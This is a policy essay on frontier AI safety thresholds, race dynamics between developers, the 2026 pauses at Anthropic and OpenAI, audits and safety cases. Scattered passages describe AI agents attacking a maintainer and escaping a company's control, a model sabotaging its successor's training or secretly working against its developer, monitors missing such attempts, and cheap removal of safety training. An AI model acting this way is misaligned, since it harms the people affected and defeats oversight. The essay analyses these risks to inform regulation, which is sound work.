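Under the Hand formula, the company's duty can shrink once an equally good open model exists. Suppose 100 criminals want help with hacking, and a filter on the company's model stops all of them from getting it. If 90 of them switch to the open model, the damage the filter prevents falls from, say, $50 million to $5 million. If the filter costs $20 million, including the inconvenience to hospitals' security staff, the formula no longer requires the company to have it.

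But this reasoning can excuse everyone at once. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and both release their models without safeguards on the same day. Each can truthfully argue that its release added nothing, because the other model was available anyway. Yet if both had held back, no novice would have had the help. Similarly, a shopkeeper who knowingly sells poison to a murderer has done wrong even if the shop next door would have sold it to him.

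An open model may also be hard to run, however well it scores on tests. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Criminals could rent the hardware or pay someone else to run the model, but some would not manage it, and hardware providers might notice what others were doing.

Both answers seem partly right. A filter protects nobody if the people it blocks can get equally good help elsewhere, and a developer should be able to remove such a filter. But the developer should have to show that this is the case, and it should not be able to cite an alternative that it helped to create. The possible harm also matters. If 10 of the 100 criminals wanted to start a pandemic and could not run the open model, stopping them could justify a very expensive filter.

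Marginal risk is a much weaker reason to relax containment. If an agent attacks a software maintainer during a test, the maintainer is harmed just as much even if a hundred other models could have done the same. Other companies' models may give criminals another way to attack, but they do not make a developer's own agents safer.

### Fixed lines and moving lines

The argument about open models is also about whether a threshold should move as other models improve. It should if only marginal risk matters, but not if a capability stays dangerous however many people have it.

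*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that moves as the best systems improve. It calls for independent audits of developers of frontier systems, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends a basic audit for all of these developers and, as a near-term goal, a more demanding one for those closest to the best. An open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind would still count as frontier, so its developer could not avoid an audit by arguing that better models existed.

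A threshold can also rise as the largest model's compute grows. In the table of ten developers, a rule covering any model that used at least a tenth of the largest model's compute would cover four models every year. Kumar and Manning made a similar calculation for real models and forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, whereas the number of models above a fixed threshold would grow every year.

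A threshold that moves with the frontier can release a developer from its duties even though its model is just as dangerous as before. Suppose a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon. Two years later, much better models exist and the threshold no longer covers this one, but it can still help the novice make the weapon. Under a fixed capability threshold, the developer would still owe the safeguards.

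The choice between a moving line and a fixed capability threshold should depend on what the duty is for. New and unexpected dangers are likely to appear first in the most advanced systems, so a moving line suits duties to search for them, such as broad audits. A fixed threshold suits safeguards against a known danger, though lawmakers need a way to retire it. In cybersecurity, defenders might use new models to find and repair the flaws that older models can exploit, which would make those older models less dangerous. Nobody can repair the human body in the same way, so a threshold for help with biological weapons may have to stay until vaccines, treatments or other defences make the weapons much less deadly.

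## Will developers keep costly duties when rivals do not?

A well-chosen threshold achieves little if the developer drops its safeguards once they become expensive. Developers are most likely to do this when a rival sells a similar model without safeguards. The rival's carelessness doesn't reduce their duty not to endanger others, just as a neighbour's unfenced pond is no reason to remove the fence around your own.

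### Two companies with unfinished safeguards

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a new model and need three more months to finish its safeguards. Each must decide whether to hold the model back or proceed, without knowing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each earns $120 million from its model. A company that proceeds alone takes $60 million of sales from the other. Holding costs a company $20 million. Each company that proceeds also risks an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry, at an expected cost of $30 million to each of the two companies.

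The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with Alder's first.

| | Birch holds | Birch proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds | 100, 100 | 10, 150 |
| Alder proceeds | 150, 10 | 60, 60 |

If Birch holds, Alder earns 150 by proceeding and 100 by holding. If Birch proceeds, Alder earns 60 by proceeding and 10 by holding. Alder therefore earns more by proceeding whatever Birch does, and Birch faces the same choice. Both proceed and earn 60 each, although each would have earned 100 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures leave out the harm to people outside the two companies, which is the main reason for having the duty.

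Now suppose customers and job applicants punish a company that proceeds alone, costing it $60 million. If both companies proceed, neither stands out, so neither is punished. Or suppose a regulator fines each company $60 million for proceeding, whatever the other does.

| | Alder's result if Birch holds | Alder's result if Birch proceeds | What Alder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 by holding, 150 by proceeding | 10 by holding, 60 by proceeding | Proceeds |
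| Loss of trust for proceeding alone | 100 by holding, 90 by proceeding | 10 by holding, 60 by proceeding | Copies Birch |
| Fine for proceeding | 100 by holding, 90 by proceeding | 10 by holding, 0 by proceeding | Holds |

With the loss of trust, each company would hold if it were sure enough that the other would. On these figures, Alder should hold only if it puts the chance of Birch holding above 83 per cent. Outside inspectors who could confirm that Birch was holding might therefore be enough to make Alder hold too. With the fine, Alder doesn't need to know what Birch is doing. But the fine must cost offenders more than $50 million on average, so if regulators catch only a quarter of them, it has to exceed $200 million.

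Companies also compete repeatedly. If Alder undercut Birch once and Birch then proceeded in every later round, Alder would gain $50 million once and lose $40 million in each later round. After two later rounds, Alder would have a net loss. The threat of retaliation is much weaker if Alder thinks, as some people in AI do, that the next model could decide the whole race.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

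In its original policy, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. According to the research organisation GovAI, a footnote in the 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

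Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic explained that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Unlike Alder's argument, which concerns the company's profits, this one concerns the safety of the world. By this reasoning, a careful company would also continue for as long as its rivals do.

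A LessWrong reader later put rough numbers on the argument, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make its rivals hurry. If the competition lowered both chances by 15 percentage points, and Anthropic had an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of success would be 55 per cent, and Anthropic would do better to drop out and leave the chance at 60. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. Nobody can measure these chances, so the argument depends heavily on how much Anthropic trusts itself.

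Anthropic also accepted that its thresholds had given it a bad incentive. It had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have obliged it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. A company that drops such obligations can be more candid about its models, but its declarations then have less effect.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It said its models had passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. That left it with a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. RAND itself said that the highest security level in its scheme, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Anthropic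 could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in similar terms. He acknowledged that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken, and wrote that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

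Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote the GovAI analysis, which gives their own views. They initially disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, because using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also welcomed the new risk reports and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

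Williams and Freund still thought that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a promise to pause attracts far more attention than one that publishes a report admitting that the risk is high. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff. They also wrote that if competition was the problem, the company should have pushed harder for regulation.

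Critics accused Anthropic of making its promise sound more binding than it was. The charge came up again in November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. The organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic can fairly reply that the policy always contained an exception and that it was always free to revise the policy. But Anthropic didn't use the exception. By its own account, the situation in which it paused while careless rivals continued had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome. People who had relied on the promise to limit what Anthropic would do in a race have good reason to feel misled, even if the text allowed the change.

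### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework still has a clause, like one Anthropic used to have, that lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to remain more protective than the rival, but that requirement is weak if the rival is very careless. A company whose filter stops 98 per cent of criminals could reduce that to 60 per cent and still do better than a rival that stops half of them. The limit on OpenAI would therefore have to come mainly from the condition that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition was met. None of the company's three posts about Astra in August and September relied on the clause.

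Anthropic's version 3.0 works in the opposite direction, by adding duties when rivals behave well. The company set out three situations:

- If it has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them.
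- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

Either approach amounts to copying the other company, as Alder does when it fears a loss of trust. The approaches differ when a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing. Under OpenAI's clause, a company that lacks evidence must keep its safeguards, while under Anthropic's it has no extra duty. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to be sure. OpenAI's default therefore seems safer for a danger that a company has created.

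The promise to delay when in the lead may also add little time for safety work. In the critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month's lead to spend on safety.

### What OpenAI held back

Reports differ on how much work OpenAI paused in August 2026. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an incident database, describes a pause in all of Astra's development. OpenAI's posts describe several narrower pauses that began on different dates.

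Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was in addition to this. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical, and the next day it paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security standard. A significant amount of that work was still on hold on 18 August. Some small experimental runs stayed on hold even after the largest run restarted.

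These dates affect what we can learn about thresholds from the episode. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as something it had already done. If the two weeks were over by then, they began no later than 4 August, before the company had concluded that Astra might be Critical. The main reason for that pause would then have been the attack rather than the threshold. OpenAI later placed the pause after the attack. Yet Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The threshold more plausibly explains the selective pause that began on 7 August and the universal monitoring of Astra's work as an agent.

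It is also hard to say how much the pause delayed Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the release date had been unclear before the pause. The larger training runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back need not have delayed the first version. The restricted release also had a commercial cost, since OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted them to.

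Monitoring may test the company's resolve better than a pause, because the expense lasts as long as the duty does. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of running models. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running models would then pay another $200 million to monitor all of that work, or $50 million to monitor a quarter of it. A rival that monitored nothing could spend that money on improving its models.

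### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks. News reports disagreed about whether the company had delayed the model's release or its training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's public release. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) also reported a pause in releases. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the company had delayed training.

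In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". The six-week figure applies only to that delay, and Amodei describes two others separately. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until its misuse classifiers were good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring and controls.

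| Company | What it held back | For how long | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Making the research environment more secure |
| OpenAI | Internal work on Astra below the new security standard | From 7 August until each task met the standard | Astra might be Critical |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
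| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security of the weights, and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of some new models | Until its classifiers improved | Classifiers below the standard it wanted |
| Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | No period given | Further testing, monitoring and controls |

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied by January.

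The delay may set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks, because its researchers can keep working on better methods and its chips can keep training existing models. Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. If Anthropic would not have been ready to start the next round until mid-December, for example, a start in early January would be only about three weeks late. The evaluators from METR and other organisations who now work inside the company might be able to check this.

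Moving staff looks like a bigger sacrifice, because people cannot improve the next model while they are working on safety and security. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

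Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. One day's price is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, especially as Nolan mentions weekend rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. But the rise counts against the idea that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down.

### Whether the promises made the difference

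If promises to stop development bind companies, a company that has made one should hold back more than a company that hasn't. In 2026, OpenAI had a written instruction to halt development at the Critical level, and it halted some of its development. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, but it still delayed a model. The passage announcing the delay mentions a higher standard of safety but no threshold. The announcement came about three weeks after Anthropic told investors that it had reached its automated-research threshold. The two may be connected, but Anthropic's published plans for that threshold did not require a delay.

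The companies had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and would have been reckless to continue unchanged, whatever its framework required. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the shift towards safety had a cost but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Anthropic faced the Center for AI Safety's statement and, on the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. These pressures resemble the loss of trust that makes Alder hold when Birch does.

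Amodei relies on such pressures in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This could offset the cost of safeguards that are cheap and easy to see. It is less likely to work for a year-long pause, which could cost a company more than disappointing some applicants would. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not.

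The rivals had also slowed down. OpenAI had again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in late September, and Anthropic began its delay in November. Each company could see that the other had accepted some delay. That fits the case in which Alder copies Birch, but it doesn't show what either company would do if the other continued without delay.

The pauses are good evidence that leading companies will accept a few weeks' delay and some continuing expense without a court order, but weak evidence that a company would keep a finished, profitable model off the market for a year while a rival sold one just as good. The closest evidence on that question is Anthropic's decision in February to withdraw the promise in anticipation of such a situation.

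### Enforcement so far

California may be unable to enforce promises that Anthropic makes only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, but Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and deals with legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote to meet its statutory obligations.

The penalties also have to be large enough to change a developer's decision. Alder gains $50 million by proceeding, so California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter it only if the state could prove more than 50 violations. A company facing the EU's maximum of €600 million would lose €60 million on average even with only a one-in-ten chance of paying it, which would probably be enough to deter it.

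Neither law has yet proved able to make a developer hold back a model. As of early December, the European Commission appears to have done no more than demand information. California is suing OpenAI under other laws, and the case has not tested the duty to follow a safety framework. SB 53 might still play a part, because one of those laws, on unfair business practices, can cover breaches of other statutes. Fear of enforcement may already have made companies more careful in ways that outsiders can't see, but OpenAI's posts about its pauses cite no legal requirement, and Amodei calls Anthropic's measures "voluntary and unilateral".

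American law also cannot easily reach Chinese developers, so one could behave like Birch without risking the fine. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead were six months, a law that made every American developer wait three months once would still leave them about three months ahead. A required delay of a year would use up the lead, unless China accepted a similar rule or its companies slowed down for some other reason.

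## Writing the duty: two developers under the competing rules

Even if a law covered every American developer, what each one owed would depend heavily on how the law was written. Two invented companies, Finch and Heron, illustrate this.

Finch has $300 million in revenue and spends $250 million on AI research each year. It is about to publish the weights of a model trained on 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heron has $20 billion in revenue, spends $12 billion on research and sells access to a model trained on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it runs on computers it controls. Both operate in California and the EU. Suppose careful tests show that either model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and that Heron's would help more.

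The table's company-style row follows the wording of Anthropic's current policy.

| Rule | What Finch owes | What Heron owes |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Reasonable care in deciding whether to publish, since nobody can recall the copies | Reasonable care in testing, filtering, monitoring, internal use and guarding the weights |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk | The same |
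| California's SB 53 | Nothing | A safety framework that it must follow, a report with each new model, incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Company-style framework | Nothing unless it adopts one, then a strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument if it adopts one, covering both its paid service and theft of the weights |
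| Entity-based regulation, starting at $1 billion of spending | Nothing | Regular reports on the whole company, and perhaps audits or a licence |

Suppose 100 people would try to make the weapon. Heron's model would raise each person's chance of success by four percentage points, but its filters and account checks stop all but two of them, so it adds 0.08 expected successes. Finch's model would raise the chance by only two points, but all 100 people can download it and remove its refusals, so it adds two expected successes. Removing refusals can be cheap. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200 of computing.

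On these figures, Finch's release is 25 times as dangerous as Heron's, and neither SB 53 nor the entity-based rule covers it. Heron is more dangerous in other ways. It probably uses its best models for its own research, where a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training. Both rules would require Heron to report on such dangers.

The EU's rule covers both companies, but its duty to protect a model from theft has little effect once Finch has published the weights. The presumption also would not apply if Finch distilled the model into one that took only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Negligence law has no such compute threshold. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. If courts followed that example, Finch could not easily escape liability by blaming the attacker. However, a company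 of Finch's size could pay for only a small part of the harm from a biological attack.

### A cheap filter, then a capability test

California could cover Finch by lowering its compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, but that would also cover many harmless models. A two-stage trigger like Amodei's, which filters models by compute and then tests their capabilities, would avoid most of this unnecessary regulation. Toh and Jain list three indicators of capability in increasing order of accuracy and cost: training compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities. They think compute "should set a floor, not a ceiling", so a model that did alarmingly well in tests would never be exempt just because it was trained with little compute.

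Suppose 100 models a year exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and a full test costs $2 million. Testing them all would cost $200 million. If the regulator first ran a $50,000 set of benchmarks on each model and fully tested only the 15 they flagged, the total would fall to $35 million. But if five of the 100 were dangerous and the benchmarks missed one dangerous model in ten, the regulator would overlook one about every two years.

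That might be tolerable for a model like Heron's, which its developer can withdraw. No one can recall a model like Finch's after release, so it seems worth requiring the full test before anyone publishes the weights of a model above the compute line. If 20 of the 100 were open-weight releases, the total would rise to about $68 million.

Toh and Jain would also consider how independently a system acts, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. They would rate the system on each of these factors and on its capability, then assign it the highest resulting tier. This would miss fewer dangerous systems but produce more false alarms. If each of the four assessments put 10 per cent of harmless systems in too high a tier, and the errors were independent, 34 per cent would be placed too high overall.

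### How far before the line

The drafter also has to decide how far below the dangerous level the duty should begin. A margin lets people argue about whether a company has crossed the threshold while the danger is still distant, as happened with Anthropic's July models, which METR considered low-risk. The margin also has to allow for slow officials, because a company can grow faster than its supervisors' timetable allows, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

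Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70, and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that scores 65 has roughly a 16 per cent chance of having a true score above 70, and one that scores 60 has about a 2 per cent chance. A drafter might let Heron release a model at 65 with ordinary safeguards, because Heron can strengthen them if later tests give a higher score. Finch needs a wider margin. If outsiders can usually add 8 points by retraining a published model, Finch's model would have to score 52 to have the same 2 per cent chance of becoming dangerous.

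### Who has to prove what

Uncertainty favours release if a regulator has to prove danger, and delay if the developer has to prove safety. METR (2026) found Anthropic's February risk report inadequately supported but did not establish that the model was dangerous, so the report would have passed under the first rule and failed under the second.

The developer chose to build the model and holds most of the evidence, so it makes sense for the developer to bear the burden of proving it safe. How sure the developer must be should depend on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a three-month delay would cost the company and the public $200 million and let the developer remove any danger, while releasing a dangerous model would cause $20 billion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, so the developer should have to be about 99 per cent sure the model is safe before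 releasing it. If the harm would be only $400 million, the developer should have to be about 50 per cent sure, which is close to the ordinary standard in civil courts.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would also require developers to justify the assumptions behind their tests. A developer would have to show that it had considered all the important threats, that its test tasks were a good guide to the real ones, and that its testers had drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, think many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified, and that development should halt when they are not. Taken literally, this rule might stop most frontier development today. It seems more reasonable for an irreversible step such as Finch's release than for every training run.

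### Safety cases

A developer can meet its burden of proof with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each, so a reviewer can challenge one claim at a time. Regulators of nuclear plants already use safety cases.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether its models would secretly work against it:

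- Training did not reward such subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect reasoning that led to it.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors catch only half of all attempts, a model that makes three attempts has a one-in-eight chance of going undetected all three times. A clean record is therefore weak evidence until the company has tested its monitors.

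Heron could use several kinds of evidence in a safety case about biological weapons, such as the strength of its filters and how quickly it bans suspicious users. Finch would lose all of this evidence by publishing its weights. Its case would depend almost entirely on showing that the model could not help much even after skilled people retrained it, but the tests in this example show that it could help without any retraining. Finch would therefore have to remove the capability or keep the weights private.

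A safety case can also become a formality. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. A company could likewise write a neat safety case that omits the threat it least wants to discuss, so someone outside the company needs to check for omissions.

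### What an auditor may see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. The researchers describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor may see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
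| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, full safety cases, and staff from several departments | Secret training runs, and problems outside the samples | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | The internals of every model, the training data and, continuously, internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
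| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, and sites and staff at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if people invested heavily and soon. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between countries that distrust each other.

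They recommend a basic audit, AAL-1, for every frontier developer and a more demanding one, AAL-2, for the most advanced. One illustrative definition of "most advanced" is having produced a system within three months of the best during the past year. Heron would probably need AAL-2 and Finch at most AAL-1.

That seems too little for Finch. An AAL-1 auditor has a few weeks or months and may miss abilities that take skill to draw out, while people who download the model will have years to find them. Finch also has little reason to hide the weights from an auditor if it is about to publish them. The level of audit should therefore depend on both how advanced the model is and whether the developer can reverse its release.

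### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have started to let outside evaluators work in-house. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, sets out what embedded evaluators need. They should be independent, protected from retaliation, and given the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff. They should be free to publish, with only limited, temporary redactions. Companies should also use several evaluation organisations and let them disagree in public.

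Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The assessment took only about half a person-year of work, so a shortage of qualified people may limit such assessments more than their cost does.

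Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, even though they cannot check the evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Its chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved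 list.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. METR may set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

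Evaluators who rely on a company's permission may also soften what they write. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, on a pilot with several companies in early 2026, METR disclosed that it offered a "silent exit option" and challenged relatively few redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises is a reason to trust those conclusions. But a legal right of access would remove much of the pressure to compromise, especially if a regulator settled disputes over redactions.

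Access alone may not change much. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A law could require Heron to respond publicly to an adverse finding before continuing, or to stop until the regulator had reviewed the finding.

### Changing the line and ending the duty

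Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while the compute thresholds in the EU and California did not change. A company can quickly correct a bad definition in its own policy, but it can also relax an inconvenient one. Drafters could let a regulator tighten a threshold at short notice but require it to publish its reasons and wait before loosening one. The looser threshold could apply only to models whose training had not yet begun, so that a company could not benefit from lobbying for a change to help launch a model it had already started training.

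Audit results should expire too. Brundage and colleagues want each result to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse automatically when these change materially. Heron would need a new review if it gave its model powerful new tools. Finch cannot know what tools other people will connect to its model. Toh and Jain also argue that an evaluation of a published model does not carry over to versions that others have altered.

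Most of Heron's duties could end when it withdrew the model, although it would still have to guard or delete the weights. Finch's model would still be available even if Finch closed down, so Finch has to take most of its care before publication. Afterwards, it could still owe a duty to warn people about newly discovered dangers and to share what it knows with those building defences.

### Evidence and values

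Research can improve all of these choices, but each also depends on a judgement about which harms and burdens are acceptable.

| Choice | What evidence can show | What remains a value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | How many dangerous models fall below it | How many harmless models to test in order to find one more |
| Margin | How large test errors are and how much retraining adds | Whether a 2 per cent chance of danger is acceptable |
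| Burden of proof | The likely costs of delay and of a wrong release | How to weigh deaths against lost benefits, and who should bear the uncertainty |
| Auditing | What auditors find at each level of access | How much secrecy and money to give up for more confidence |
| Revision and ending | Whether defences have made a capability less dangerous | How much remaining risk people should have to live with |

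Better evidence would not end the argument over Finch's release. Toh and Jain recognise that open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, study them independently and rely less on a few large companies. Two people could agree on the size of those benefits and the chance of an attack, yet disagree about whether to let Finch publish, because the people who might die in an attack never agreed to the risk.

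They could also disagree about who should pay, since the same testing bill is a greater burden for Finch, the smaller company, than for Heron. A public fund could pay for Finch's test, which would help Finch without exposing anyone to a less thoroughly tested model.
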